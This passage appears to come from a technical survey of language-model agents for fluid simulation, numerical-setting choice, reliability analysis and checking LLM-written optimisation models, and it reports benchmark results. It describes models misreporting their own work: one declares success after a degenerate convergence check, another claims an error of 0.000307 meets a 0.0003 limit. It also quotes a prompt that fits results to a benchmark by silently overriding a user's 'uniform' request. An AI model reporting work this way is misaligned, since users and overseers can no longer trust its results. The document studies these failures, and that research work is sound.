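| 5 | 99 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 106 | 96.4% |

The 0.9% measures almost nothing about the agent, since most cases need one call to build the mesh and another to solve. Shi and Zhang treat 71.8% as the score without repair and attribute the rise to 96.4% to repair. But some cases need more than two calls even when nothing goes wrong. The ten shallow-water cases, for instance, need a call in between to set the initial water depth, so the six cases gained at the third call might not include any repairs.

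### What a score of 100% means

FoamBench counts a case as solved only if it runs and its solution is close to a reference. The measure is the normalised mean squared error,

NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²

where yᵢ is the reference value at a point and ŷᵢ is the agent's value. The limit is 10%, which is looser than it sounds because the differences are squared. If every velocity were 30% too high, the error would be 9% and the case would pass.

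The measure can also count a sound simulation as a failure. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports an agent that ran all 16 of FoamBench's advanced cases, which experts wrote separately from the 110 cases, but succeeded on only 43.8% of them. Part of the gap may come from comparing results point by point, because small differences in the mesh or in where a boundary is placed can produce large errors even when the flow is physically plausible.

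Of the other benchmarks in Shi and Zhang's comparison, only FEABench, the COMSOL test, checks a numerical answer. On the rest, a case passes if it converges or, in some of the original tests, if a language-model judge accepts it. But a case can run and still give the wrong answer. In Somasekharan and colleagues' results for Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 83.6% of the 110 cases ran but only 33.6% also matched the reference. The perfect scores on NL2FOAM and MCP-SIM therefore mean that every simulation finished, but some or many could still be wrong.

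The two headline scores measure different things. Yue and colleagues' 88.2% for Foam-Agent is the share of cases that ran, whereas Shi and Zhang say their 96.4% counts only cases whose fields matched. By that standard Foam-Agent's published score is 33.6%, so the gap is about 63 points rather than eight. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the design, because Foam-Agent was using a model from 2024.

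### Do specialised designs still help?

In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three older systems and their own on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They accepted a case only if it finished, passed numerical checks such as conservation of mass, and gave the right values for the requested quantities.

| System | Ran, of 126 | Accepted | Repair limit | Average minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
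| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 6 | 10 loops | 4 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 5 | 25 loops | 58 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 21 | 3 rounds | 1.5 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 52 | 2 hours | 15 |

EasyFoam is a general coding agent with written guidance on fluid dynamics, a fixed sequence of stages, and checks on each stage. Its lead over the older systems supports Shi and Zhang. The older systems were at a disadvantage, though, because Yin and colleagues, who built EasyFoam, had to adapt them to a newer version of OpenFOAM and may not have got the best performance from them.

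The best argument for specialised design starts with Shi and Zhang's own prompt, which is hardly generic. It contains several pages of OpenFOAM advice, including an example with a water depth of 0.009 m "in a bump region". One of FoamBench's 11 tutorials is a shallow-water flow over a square bump. The prompt instructs the agent to keep such special values even if the request specifies "uniform" initial conditions. This helps the agent match the benchmark's reference, but a user who wanted uniform depth would get the wrong initial depth without warning. Shi and Zhang acknowledge that the prompt is a small substitute for specialised machinery.

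Experiments that keep the model fixed also show that some additions to the agent help. Yin and colleagues' agent had 23 of 63 FoamBench cases accepted without guidance or repair, and 31 with the guidance. Repair aimed at the faulty stage raised this to 35. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 30 tasks on wind around buildings. Working alone, the agent scored at least 60 points out of 100 on 28 tasks, but 60 is the maximum for complete and traceable files. It earned points for the numerical results on only 6 tasks. A harness that compared the reported values with the raw output, and sent errors back for repair, raised this to 17 tasks.

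None of these gains required splitting the work among a planner, a writer and a reviewer. With a strong model, such roles no longer seem worthwhile, while expert knowledge and checks by separate programs still do. In *OpenFOAMGPT 2.0*, Feng (2025) reported 100% success for four specialised agents over more than 450 simulations, but did not compare them with a general coding agent. Shi and Zhang expect specialised systems to remain useful when a general agent cannot access the software, when roles match those of a human team, or when a cheaper model has to do the work. Qwen3.5-Plus, which solved only 85 FoamBench cases, would be a good model for testing whether specialised systems help cheaper models.

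### When to stop repairing

A repair limit is a crude rule for escalation. Another attempt makes sense while

p × H > c

where p is the chance that it solves the case, H is the cost of bringing in a human, and c is the cost of the attempt. Shi and Zhang's counts give a rough value for p. After five calls, 11 cases remained unsolved, and up to five further calls on each solved 7 of them. That is at most 55 calls, so each call had at least a 13% chance of finishing a case. Continuing was therefore worthwhile if a call cost less than about an eighth of an engineer's intervention. That is easily true of a tutorial that runs in minutes, but perhaps not of a simulation that occupies a computing cluster for a day. Shi and Zhang say that the curve levels off at ten calls, but they tried no higher limit, so their data can't show where further attempts stop paying.

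More attempts don't necessarily give better answers. Foam-Agent had the highest loop limit in Yin and colleagues' comparison and took by far the longest, yet it had the fewest cases accepted. With repair, all of the same 63 cases as before ran, up from 51, but only 35 were accepted, up from 31. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which includes 14 OpenFOAM tasks, likewise found that success depended on whether the agent stopped believing its setup was correct when it saw an implausible value, not on the length of the run or the number of checks.

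A repeated error is a better sign that an agent is stuck than a high number of repair attempts. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the solver finished normally, but the program that checked the log missed the final time because the line began with a space. An agent instructed to retry the whole case identified the problem, but it ran everything again and got the same result. The full system removed the space and the check passed. Shi and Zhang's prompt requires the agent to change strategy if the same error occurs three times, for example by choosing another tutorial. If the new strategy also fails, it is sensible to hand over to a human.

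Another good time to ask the user is when the only remaining fix would change their problem. A lower inlet speed may well stop a simulation from crashing, but Shi and Zhang's prompt forbids the agent from changing anything the request specifies. Only the user can decide whether a lower speed is acceptable. The user also needs to know what the agent has already tried. Foam-Agent keeps a record of errors and changes, but the published algorithm returns only the word "FAILURE".

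A limit on attempts can't detect a simulation that finishes with the wrong answer. If EasyFoam had called a human only when a run failed to finish, it would have handed over 3 of its 126 cases and missed another 71 that finished but did not meet the requirements.

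## Choosing the method and the numerical settings of a simulation

An agent can describe the right problem and still compute it badly. Every simulation has settings that are part of the calculation and not the physics, such as the grid spacing, the time step and the tolerance at which an iterative solver stops. Settings that are too coarse give a wrong answer, often without an error message, while settings that are too fine give the right answer but can take hundreds of times more computation than necessary.

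### What extra accuracy costs

In an *explicit* simulation, the program computes each time step directly from the one before. The calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than about one cell in a single step, so smaller cells require shorter steps. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid multiplies the number of cells by 8 and doubles the number of time steps, so the work grows by a factor of about 16. In Abaqus' *How the mesh affects the stable time increment and CPU time*, going from 25 × 5 × 5 elements to 50 × 10 × 10 multiplied the measured computing time by 16.67.

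With many common methods, the error shrinks with the square of the spacing. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a finite element system run by several agents, confirmed this on two test problems with known solutions, where halving the spacing cut the error about fourfold. If halving the spacing takes 16 times the work, one more correct decimal digit takes about 100 times the work.

The tolerance involves a similar trade-off. An iterative solver improves a guess until the remaining error in its equations falls below the tolerance. A tight tolerance requires more iterations, and a loose one can stop the solver before it has improved the guess much.

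Engineers usually choose numerical settings by experiment. In a grid convergence study, which the NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* explains, they repeat the simulation on finer and finer grids and see how much the answer still changes. Agents can do this too, but the grids must differ enough for the comparison to reveal the error. The agent system in *AI CFD Scientist* (2026) compared three grids before its main fluid-dynamics runs and required the results to change by less than 5%. Neighbouring grids differed by only 10% in cell counts near the wall and 5% elsewhere. If the error shrinks with the square of the spacing, a 5% change after a 10% refinement leaves an error of about 24%, while the same change after halving the spacing would leave less than 2%.

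### A benchmark that counts the cost

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether language models can choose such settings without wasting computation. The main results cover 11 simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas. The benchmark measures the computation in each run by counting basic operations, for instance the number of cells times the number of time steps, so the figures don't depend on the computer. For a twelfth simulator, the plasma code EPOCH, only running time could be measured, and its results are reported separately.

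In each task the model sets one parameter to reach low, medium or high accuracy, while the others stay fixed. In 2,643 tasks it gets a single guess. In another 2,304 it gets up to ten trials, and after each one it learns whether the result has converged, how much the result differs from that of a finer run, and how much computation it has used so far.

The reference is a brute-force scan, which needs no language model. The scan starts with a coarse value and keeps doubling the resolution, or halving the time step, until two successive runs agree within the required tolerance. Where finer isn't simply better, it tries evenly spaced values and keeps the cheapest one that works. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the model's result comes close enough to the reference result. The efficiency of a task is

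E = (C_ref / C_model) × S

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a single guess, C_ref is the cost of the cheapest adequate run that the scan found. For repeated trials, it is the cost of the whole scan, coarse runs included. An efficiency of 0.5 therefore means that the model spent twice as much as the reference. The averages below are geometric means over successful tasks only.

| Model | One guess: success | One guess: efficiency | Up to ten trials: success | Up to ten trials: efficiency |
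|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 0.39 | 80.8% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 0.38 | 66.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 0.44 | 77.1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 0.39 | 67.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 0.20 | 70.6% | 0.43 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Their first guesses succeeded 45% to 62% of the time, and only 34% to 50% when the task required high accuracy. Repeated trials raised the success rate to between 66% and 81%, but the successful searches cost 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as the scan. With failed tasks included, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B cost slightly less than the scan, but some of that spending went to tasks they failed.

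The models were better at finding a grid that works than at judging how much computation it needs. Their first guesses at grid resolution succeeded 56% of the time, but with an efficiency of only 0.28. First guesses at solver-specific parameters succeeded only 33% of the time, but the successful ones had an efficiency of 0.86. Trial and error helped most with these unfamiliar parameters, raising their success rate to 61%.

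On a task like this, a model that guesses the resolution better can't save much compute over a scan, because coarse runs take so little. In a one-dimensional explicit simulation, each doubling of the resolution quadruples the compute, so all the runs before the last one together take about a third as much as the last. A guess that is one doubling too fine takes four times as much compute as needed. Even a perfect guess needs a finer run to confirm it, and those two runs together would take only about 6% less compute than the whole scan.

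The benchmark favours the scan in one respect, because the team removed tasks that the scan couldn't solve. It also favours the models, because it doesn't count the computation used by the finer runs that check their results.

### How the searches went wrong

Experts who read the logs found five recurring failures. In the one they call a *false positive*, the model accepts a result because the check returns "converged". In one task, the model had to choose the stopping tolerance of a heat solver. It chose 0.1, which was so loose that the solver stopped after one iteration. The check repeated the run with a tolerance ten times tighter, but that run also stopped after one iteration, so the two results were identical and the measured error was zero. The output included the iteration count, which an engineer would have found suspicious, but the model reported success.

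*Blind exploration* means changing the setting without learning from the results. In another heat problem, a grid spacing of 0.025 gave an error of 0.000307, just above the limit of 0.0003. The model then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, none of which did better, and declared that 0.000307 met the limit. The scan had ended at a spacing of 0.01. The model's own runs took 57 million operations. The checks, which were not counted against the model, took another 787 million because each irregular spacing needed its own finer run for comparison. A scan avoids most of this extra computation because each run also checks the previous one.

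Some searches went on too long, which Cao and colleagues class as *misunderstanding the instructions*. In a simulation of flow around obstacles, the first grid met the task's tolerance using 2.7 million operations. The model doubled the resolution five more times until the simulation became unstable, by which point it had used 40.6 billion operations, about 15,000 times as many as the first run. It had been instructed to limit computation, but the tolerance was so loose that the first grid passed with velocities about 35% away from those on the next grid, and an engineer might well have refined once or twice too.

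With *prior bias*, the model gives its usual value whatever the problem. For a parameter that controls how much a flow solver smooths out sharp fronts, Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 in all 134 cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 117, although the scan gave 1.0 in 87% of the cases. With a *conservative strategy*, the model chooses settings that give far more accuracy than the user asked for. In EPOCH, one model chose 1,000 particles per cell "for statistical accuracy", which was 100 times the reference value and made the run take 200 times as much computation.

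### Worked examples and longer reasoning

An engineering team usually has records of old runs that it could show to the model. Cao and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five of the simulators. Each example gave the settings of an earlier run, whether it had converged and, in two of the three versions, how much computation it had used.

| Examples in the prompt | One guess: success | Up to ten trials: success |
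|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 64.1% |
| Same accuracy level, with costs | 63.8% | 53.2% |
| Same accuracy level, without costs | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| All accuracy levels, with costs | 75.4% | 46.3% |

The examples improved first guesses by 17 to 29 percentage points but made the longer searches worse. With examples, the model did better with one guess than with ten trials, although it could have started the search with the same guess. Cao and colleagues think the examples kept the model close to settings it had already seen. The instructions for the longer search also required a fairly coarse starting value, so the model may have started from a worse setting or stopped too soon.

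Longer reasoning did not significantly change success rates overall. On high-accuracy tasks, GPT-5's first guess succeeded 48% of the time with minimal reasoning effort and 59% with high effort, but its success rate with repeated trials fell from 85% to 76%. In one example, it chose a time-step factor of 0.4 with minimal effort and 0.3 with high effort, and justified each as a balance between accuracy and computation without calculating it. Cao and colleagues attribute such values to remembered defaults.

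### Letting a program do the search

Cao and colleagues recommend that an agent call a scanning routine instead of adjusting the setting by its own judgement. They also tested having the model choose a starting value and a program scan from there. This raised the success rate by 8.6 percentage points over the model's own trial and error, but used nearly twice as much computation as a plain scan.

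The extra computation came from cautious starting values. In one task the model began with a time-step factor of 0.10 when 0.50 would have been enough, and the search used 13.8 times as much computation as necessary. In another it began with 0.25 instead of 0.50 and used 5.7 times as much. The scan only moves towards finer settings, so it accepted the starting value at once and never tested a coarser one. Cao and colleagues recommend starting from an intermediate value. When finer settings are always more accurate, starting too coarse wastes less computation than starting too fine, and the agent's judgement is better used to decide which result matters and how accurate it has to be.

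Scanning becomes impractical when several settings have to change together. Trying 20 values of one setting takes 20 runs, but trying every combination of 20 values for three settings takes 8,000. The usual alternative is *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to predict the results of untried combinations and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then chooses the next combination to run, favouring good predicted results and high uncertainty, and updates the model with the outcome.

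On SimulCost's single-parameter tasks, the language models succeeded slightly more often than Bayesian optimisation and used computation more efficiently. At low accuracy their average efficiency was 2.13, against 1.05 for Bayesian optimisation. (These are arithmetic means over the simulators, so they can't be compared with the efficiencies in the first table.) Bayesian optimisation tends to try extreme values early because they are the most informative, and an extremely fine grid takes a great deal of computation. Most of the language models' lead comes from a single heat solver. Without it, the low-accuracy averages are 0.66 and 0.55. At high accuracy the two methods tie at 0.71, even with that solver included.

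A newer model did better in a search over many parameters. In *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 adjust 12 parameters of a simulated universe until its matter clustered as it did in a target. These parameters describe physics rather than numerical precision, but the search is difficult for the same reason, because every trial takes a lot of computation. Over 20 experiments, the agent needed a median of 8.5 simulations, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation.

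The agent could also read a guide that linked each kind of mismatch to the parameters most likely to correct it, and it had a free, approximate calculation for five of the 12 parameters. Bayesian optimisation had neither aid and spent its first five runs on random values. Tirapongprasert and Ho did not test these aids separately, so the result supports giving an agent expert knowledge more than it shows that language models search better. The harness also determined when a run matched the target, which prevented the agent from stopping too early or too late. Different parameter combinations can produce the same clustering, so a match didn't always mean the parameters were right, and some ended further from their true values than they had started.

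### Choosing an analysis method before running it

Sometimes the agent has to choose between entirely different methods. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, studied this for the question of how likely a structure is to fail when its loads, dimensions and materials are uncertain. The user supplies a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity and a formula g that is zero or negative when the structure fails. The result is the failure probability P_f, which engineers often convert into a reliability index,

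β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher β means a safer structure. In one of the problems, a steel column has a 0.39% chance of buckling, so β is 2.66. The framework sorts the candidate methods into three categories:

- The *first-order reliability method* (FORM) finds the most likely combination of values at which the structure fails, and treats the boundary between safety and failure as flat there. It is fast, but can be badly wrong if the boundary is strongly curved or there are several separate ways to fail. This category also includes two refinements of FORM.
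- *Monte Carlo simulation* draws random values and counts the failures. It makes no assumption about the boundary, but needs about 400/P_f samples for a typical error of 5%. That is roughly 100,000 for the column and many millions for a rare failure.
- *Advanced sampling* includes methods such as subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events and multiplies their probabilities. For an offshore platform with a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million, it needed 300,000 evaluations. Monte Carlo would have needed some 40 billion.

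The best choice depends on how rare the failure is and how well FORM's approximation holds, and nobody knows either until the analysis is done. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, to predict the best category of method from the problem description. They solved 150 synthetic problems with every method and labelled each problem by a fixed rule. If β was above 3.5, the label was advanced sampling. Otherwise, the label was FORM if FORM's β was within 5% of the Monte Carlo value, and Monte Carlo if it wasn't. They then tested the model on 20 new problems.

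| Model choosing the method | FORM problems correct (of 8) | Monte Carlo problems correct (of 6) | Advanced problems correct (of 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, larger and untrained | 8 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, trained | 7 | 4 | 2 | 65% |

The untrained small model did no better than a program that always answers "FORM", even though its prompt spelled out the rule. Training made it give that answer less often, but with only 20 problems, neither of the trained model's leads is statistically significant. The trained model also missed four of the six rare failures. Not every miss matters, because the rule sends all rare failures to advanced sampling, even when FORM would be accurate enough. The whole system used FORM on three rare-failure problems and still came within 0.02 of the reference β.

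In the full system, other agents turn the user's description into a specification and write code that calls tested solvers. All 20 analyses ran, and the median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when the larger Gemma model stated an answer without running anything. But a poor choice of method can produce a wrong result without any warning. For a bridge girder with a strongly curved failure boundary, the system chose FORM and reported a failure probability of 0.12%, about one-nineteenth of the reference value of 2.3%.

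The system asks the user to confirm the category before it runs, and after a FORM analysis it offers a more accurate calculation. Jeon and colleagues did not test whether that offer corrects such errors, and the non-experts they built the system for may not know when to accept it. A small Monte Carlo run would be a more dependable safeguard. In 1,000 random samples, a girder with the reported failure probability would fail about once, while this one would fail about 23 times. Each sample in these problems only requires evaluating a formula, so the check takes very little computing time. Choosing the right method beforehand would matter much more if each sample required a finite element simulation, but the framework can't yet handle such problems.

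## Optimisation models that solve correctly but describe the wrong problem

In the steel-bar example, the optimiser reported "optimal" although the agent had left out the deflection limit. Such omissions are even harder to detect in business problems. In a fluid simulation, a program can check that mass is conserved, but few such laws apply to a production plan or a delivery schedule. Most of the rules come from the business, and the agent's only source for them is the request.

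### From a request to a formulation

Suppose the owner of a workshop wants to know what to make this week. A chair earns 30 and takes 2 hours of work, and a table earns 50 and takes 4. The staff can work 40 hours in total, and the shop can sell at most 12 chairs. To solve this with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, an agent has to write four things:

1. **Variables.** The owner chooses the number of chairs, c, and the number of tables, t. The agent also has to state whether each may be a fraction.
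2. **Objective.** Maximise the earnings, 30c + 50t.
3. **Constraints.** The working hours require 2c + 4t ≤ 40, and the sales limit requires c ≤ 12. Neither number may be negative.
4. **Code.** Each constraint becomes roughly one line of Python, such as `model.addConstr(c <= 12)`.

A chair earns 15 per hour of work and a table earns 12.50. The best plan is to make the 12 chairs that the shop can sell and spend the other 16 hours on 4 tables, which earns 560. If the agent omits the sales limit, Gurobi puts all 40 hours into 20 chairs and reports 600 as the optimum without warning. The shop would then sell only 12 of the 20 chairs and earn 360.

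The request included the sales limit, but other constraints are so obvious to a person that nobody writes them down. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding how much water a network can carry from one reservoir to another. At every reservoir in between, the outflow must equal the inflow. This rule wasn't in the request, and GPT-4o-mini left it out of its optimisation model. Yet it identified the task as a "maximum flow" problem, and when the researchers asked it to write out the standard version of that problem, it included the rule.

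Peran and colleagues report that only 21% to 31% of failures are pure coding errors. The rest usually produce no error message for a repair loop to act on.

### Silent errors in retail planning

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 retail planning problems they wrote for the purpose. The basic version has three products with different shelf lives, five distribution centres and 20 periods. The language model has to minimise the total cost of purchases, storage, waste and lost sales by deciding how much to order and when. Variations add minimum orders, delivery times or transfers between centres.

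Each model wrote Python code for Gurobi. Lian and colleagues counted a formulation as right if its optimum came within 0.01% of the optimum from a hand-written reference, or within 1% for the problems with discrete order rules. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of problems:

| Model and method | Feasible solution, of 190 | Right | Feasible but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, one prompt | 173 | 1 | 172 |
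| DeepSeek-V3.2 with ReLoop | 185 | 11 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one prompt | 137 | 43 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with ReLoop | 190 | 59 | 131 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's code returned a feasible solution 91.1% of the time, but the formulation was right only 0.5% of the time. Allowing a 1% tolerance on every problem raises the score only to 3.7%, so small inaccuracies explain little of this gap. If a formulation leaves the opening stock undefined, the optimiser can start with unlimited free stock and return a cost near zero. If premium stock may fill orders for the basic product, a language model may reverse the rule and let basic stock fill premium orders. In pilot tests, four leading models made that mistake about 35% of the time.

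The scoring may be somewhat harsh. Lian and colleagues deliberately left equations and boundary conditions out of the prompts, and their reference includes assumptions that might not suit another retailer. It measures storage at the start of each period, before any sales, and charges no storage cost for goods in their last period. When the description doesn't settle such a point, a reasonable reading can be marked wrong, and the agent would have to ask the user what was intended.

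ReLoop, the team's own system, first has the model work in four steps: understand the request, write the mathematics, write the code, and check the code against the request. If the code crashes or has no feasible solution, a repair loop sends the error back to the model, along with the smallest set of constraints that contradict one another. For Claude Opus 4.6, the four-step prompt accounted for the whole increase in correct formulations, from 43 to 59. The repairs got the remaining code to run but produced no more correct answers. As a result, a feasible solution was no more likely to be correct with ReLoop than without it (both 31%), and the number of silent errors rose from 94 to 131.

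### Changing a number and solving again

ReLoop also has a test for silent errors that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It changes a number that should affect the optimum, solves again and checks whether the optimum changes. In the workshop example, setting the chair limit to 0 makes the correct model switch to 10 tables, and its earnings fall from 560 to 500. The faulty model's earnings stay at 600 because it omits the limit.

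A language model lists the constraints and the objective terms that it finds in the request. For each one, a program then makes an extreme change to the number behind it, such as multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100. It solves the problem again and calculates

r = |z′ − z| / |z|

where z is the original optimum and z′ the new one. If r is below 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint or term as missing and asks for a repair. Between 5% and 30% it records the result as uncertain and changes nothing. Above 30%, or if the problem becomes infeasible, it treats the constraint or term as present. The right workshop model moves by 11%, so ReLoop would leave it alone. The faulty one moves by 0% and would go to repair.

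To stop bad repairs from spoiling good models, ReLoop also restores the old code whenever a repair shifts the optimum by more than 4%. Adding the sales limit shifts it from 600 to 560, or 6.7%, so the algorithm as published would find the missing constraint, add it and then remove it. This rule is more likely to block a correct repair when the missing constraint has a larger effect on the answer.

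On RetailOpt-190, the perturbation test produced no additional correct formulations for either model. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 shorter problems, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 75.4% to 79.8% by correcting 11 formulations and making 2 correct ones wrong. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error. Wrong formulations of the shorter problems tend to lack a single constraint or cost, whereas a retail model with the wrong overall structure can still react plausibly when a number changes. Also, the same language model writes both the code and the list of constraints that the test depends on. If it leaves the sales limit out of both, the test does not check for it.

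### When a correct model fails

If a table earns 70 instead of 50, tables bring in 17.50 per hour, more than chairs, so the best plan is 10 tables and no chairs, which earns 700. The sales limit is now *slack*, meaning it doesn't restrict the best plan. Setting the chair limit to 0 still gives a best plan that earns 700, so ReLoop's test would report the limit as missing even though the model contains it.

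A different threshold wouldn't help, because the models with and without the limit give the same optimum whatever the limit is. Li and Hai (2026) prove more generally in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that any such test with a threshold above zero will reject some correct models. The omission does no harm in this week's plan, but if the owner reuses the faulty model when tables earn 50 again, it will give a plan of 20 chairs.

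Li and Hai's alternative is to test only for reactions that every correct model must show. Each number in the request first gets a type. The 40 hours and the 12 chairs are capacities, the 30 and 50 are rewards, and the 2 and 4 are rates of use. Other requests contain requirements, costs and shares of a total. The types determine how the optimum may react:

- **Direction.** More of a capacity can never make the best plan worse, and a higher requirement can never make it better. If a bigger budget gives a worse plan, the agent may have written "at least" where the user meant "at most".
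- **Curvature.** When fractions are allowed, extra capacity never brings increasing returns. The workshop's first 24 hours go into chairs at 15 an hour, and later hours go into tables at 12.50. Earnings with 24 hours (360) must therefore be no lower than the average of the earnings with 0 hours and with 48 hours (330).
- **Limits.** Some extreme values have a known result. If a chair took a million hours, the workshop should earn the same as with no chairs at all, which is 500. If the agent typed the 2 hours into the code as a fixed number, the earnings stay at 560 and the test fails.

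Li and Hai prove that any model that uses the numbers in their stated roles passes these tests. A failed test therefore proves a fault, provided that the types are right, but a faulty model can also pass. For example, the workshop model without a sales limit passes all three tests. Longer hours raise its earnings, the return per hour never increases, and it switches to 10 tables if a chair takes a million hours.

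Li and Hai add a stronger limit test to find missing constraints. It requires a trusted formulation. If setting a capacity to zero makes the trusted formulation infeasible, the agent's model must become infeasible too. Even this test doesn't apply to the sales limit, because the workshop can still make tables when it sells no chairs.

### What the falsification tests catch and miss

Li and Hai took 326 correct formulations from NL4OPT, a collection of short word problems, and made 6,947 copies with one deliberate error each. They compared their tests with their own version of ReLoop's threshold test, which left out ReLoop's repair stage. The table gives the share of models that each method flagged as faulty.

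| Error in the model | Falsification tests with a trusted formulation | Falsification tests without one | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| "At most" and "at least" reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
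| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Superfluous constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

Li and Hai call the first five kinds of error core errors, and their tests caught 56.1% of them. That figure assumes a trusted formulation, which a real user doesn't have. Without one, the detection rate calculated from the table is about 29%, and the tests caught no missing constraints, because nothing left in the agent's model shows that the constraint should be there.

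The threshold test caught far more missing constraints, but it also rejected more than half of the correct models. It was only about 1.6 times as likely to flag a model with a missing constraint as a correct one, so a single flag is weak evidence that a constraint is missing.

A much simpler check in Li and Hai's system would catch the workshop error. A language model first extracts the numbers from the request, then in a second pass writes an optimisation model that refers to those numbers by name. The system rejects any optimisation model that leaves one of the numbers unused, unless that number is a share of a total. The workshop model never uses the 12, so the system would reject it before the optimiser started. The check would still miss the error with the water network's balance rule, because that rule contains no number.

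The tests cannot detect some errors. Doubling the whole objective leaves the best plan unchanged, so Li and Hai consider it harmless, but it would mislead a user who budgets with the reported profit. The tests also miss an extra constraint if it doesn't affect the optimum at any of the values tested. A unit error in a single number passes almost every test. The main test that catches it swaps all the figures of two interchangeable products and checks that the optimum stays the same.

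The 0.0% false-alarm rate also depends on each number having the correct type. In a trial closer to real use, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, both assigned the types and wrote the optimisation models. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 NL4OPT models that had the right optimum. Li and Hai reviewed all 155, with a language model making the first pass, and found real defects in 23%. The other flags came from wrong types, such as a rate of use that Qwen had labelled as a requirement. When the system skipped tests where a number's type contradicted how the optimisation model used it, the flags fell from 155 to 13. But the share of wrong models that it caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

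### Comparing the mathematics with the code

Agents often write a formulation as mathematics before they write the code, and the two can disagree. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for mismatches with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. It searches for a plan that the code allows but the mathematics forbids, and then for the reverse. If the mathematics limits chairs to 12 and the code doesn't, the first search might return 13 chairs and no tables. If the solver proves that neither kind of plan exists, the code and the mathematics allow exactly the same plans for the given numbers. A third search looks for two plans that the objective in the code and the objective in the mathematics rank differently.

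The method still works when constraints are slack, because the search covers every feasible plan. It would find the 13 chairs even when tables earn 70 and the best plan contains no chairs. But the method is limited to linear formulations.

When the two versions disagree, ORSMT can generate new code from the mathematics, or new mathematics from the code, and repeat the checks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 3,034 problems with language models of six sizes. The share of outputs in which the mathematics matched the code rose from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that matched and also had the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%, so in nearly half of all outputs the mathematics and the code agreed on a wrong answer. If an agent forgets the sales limit in both, comparing them won't reveal the omission. ORSMT can also check a model against the rules in the request, but only after those rules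 have been translated into logic. It reports as undecided any rule that it can't translate.

### Language models as reviewers

Another language model can compare the result with the original request. In Opt-Verifier, one agent translates the formulation back into words and another compares those words with the structure of the original problem. Two more agents do the same with the solution. A plan to make 20 chairs obviously contradicts a limit of 12, and this kind of check works whenever the plan breaks the rule that the agent forgot. When tables earn 70, the plan contains no chairs, so comparing it with the request doesn't reveal the missing limit.

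Opt-Verifier, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, averaged 64.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for a plain prompt. Some of that gain may come from an earlier step, in which the model names the problem type and lists its usual constraints before writing anything.

Lian and colleagues object that a language model reviewing code shares the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Li and Hai's results are more favourable to reviewers. They tested 132 faulty and 60 correct optimisation models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judged each one five times and took the majority verdict, caught 93.2% of the faulty models and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. The falsification tests caught 47.7% of the faulty models and flagged none of the correct ones. But the researchers had inserted the errors into correct formulations, and such errors may be easier to spot than a misreading of the problem that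 the reviewer would also make.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reviewed Qwen's real outputs, it flagged as wrong 35.6% of the optimisation models that had the right optimum. Some of those flags may be justified, because a wrong formulation can have the right optimum. On the panel, most of its false flags were for models that allowed fractions, as the reference did, when the reviewer judged that whole numbers were required. The two methods can work together, since a failed falsification test proves an error without a second opinion, and the reviewer can look for other errors.

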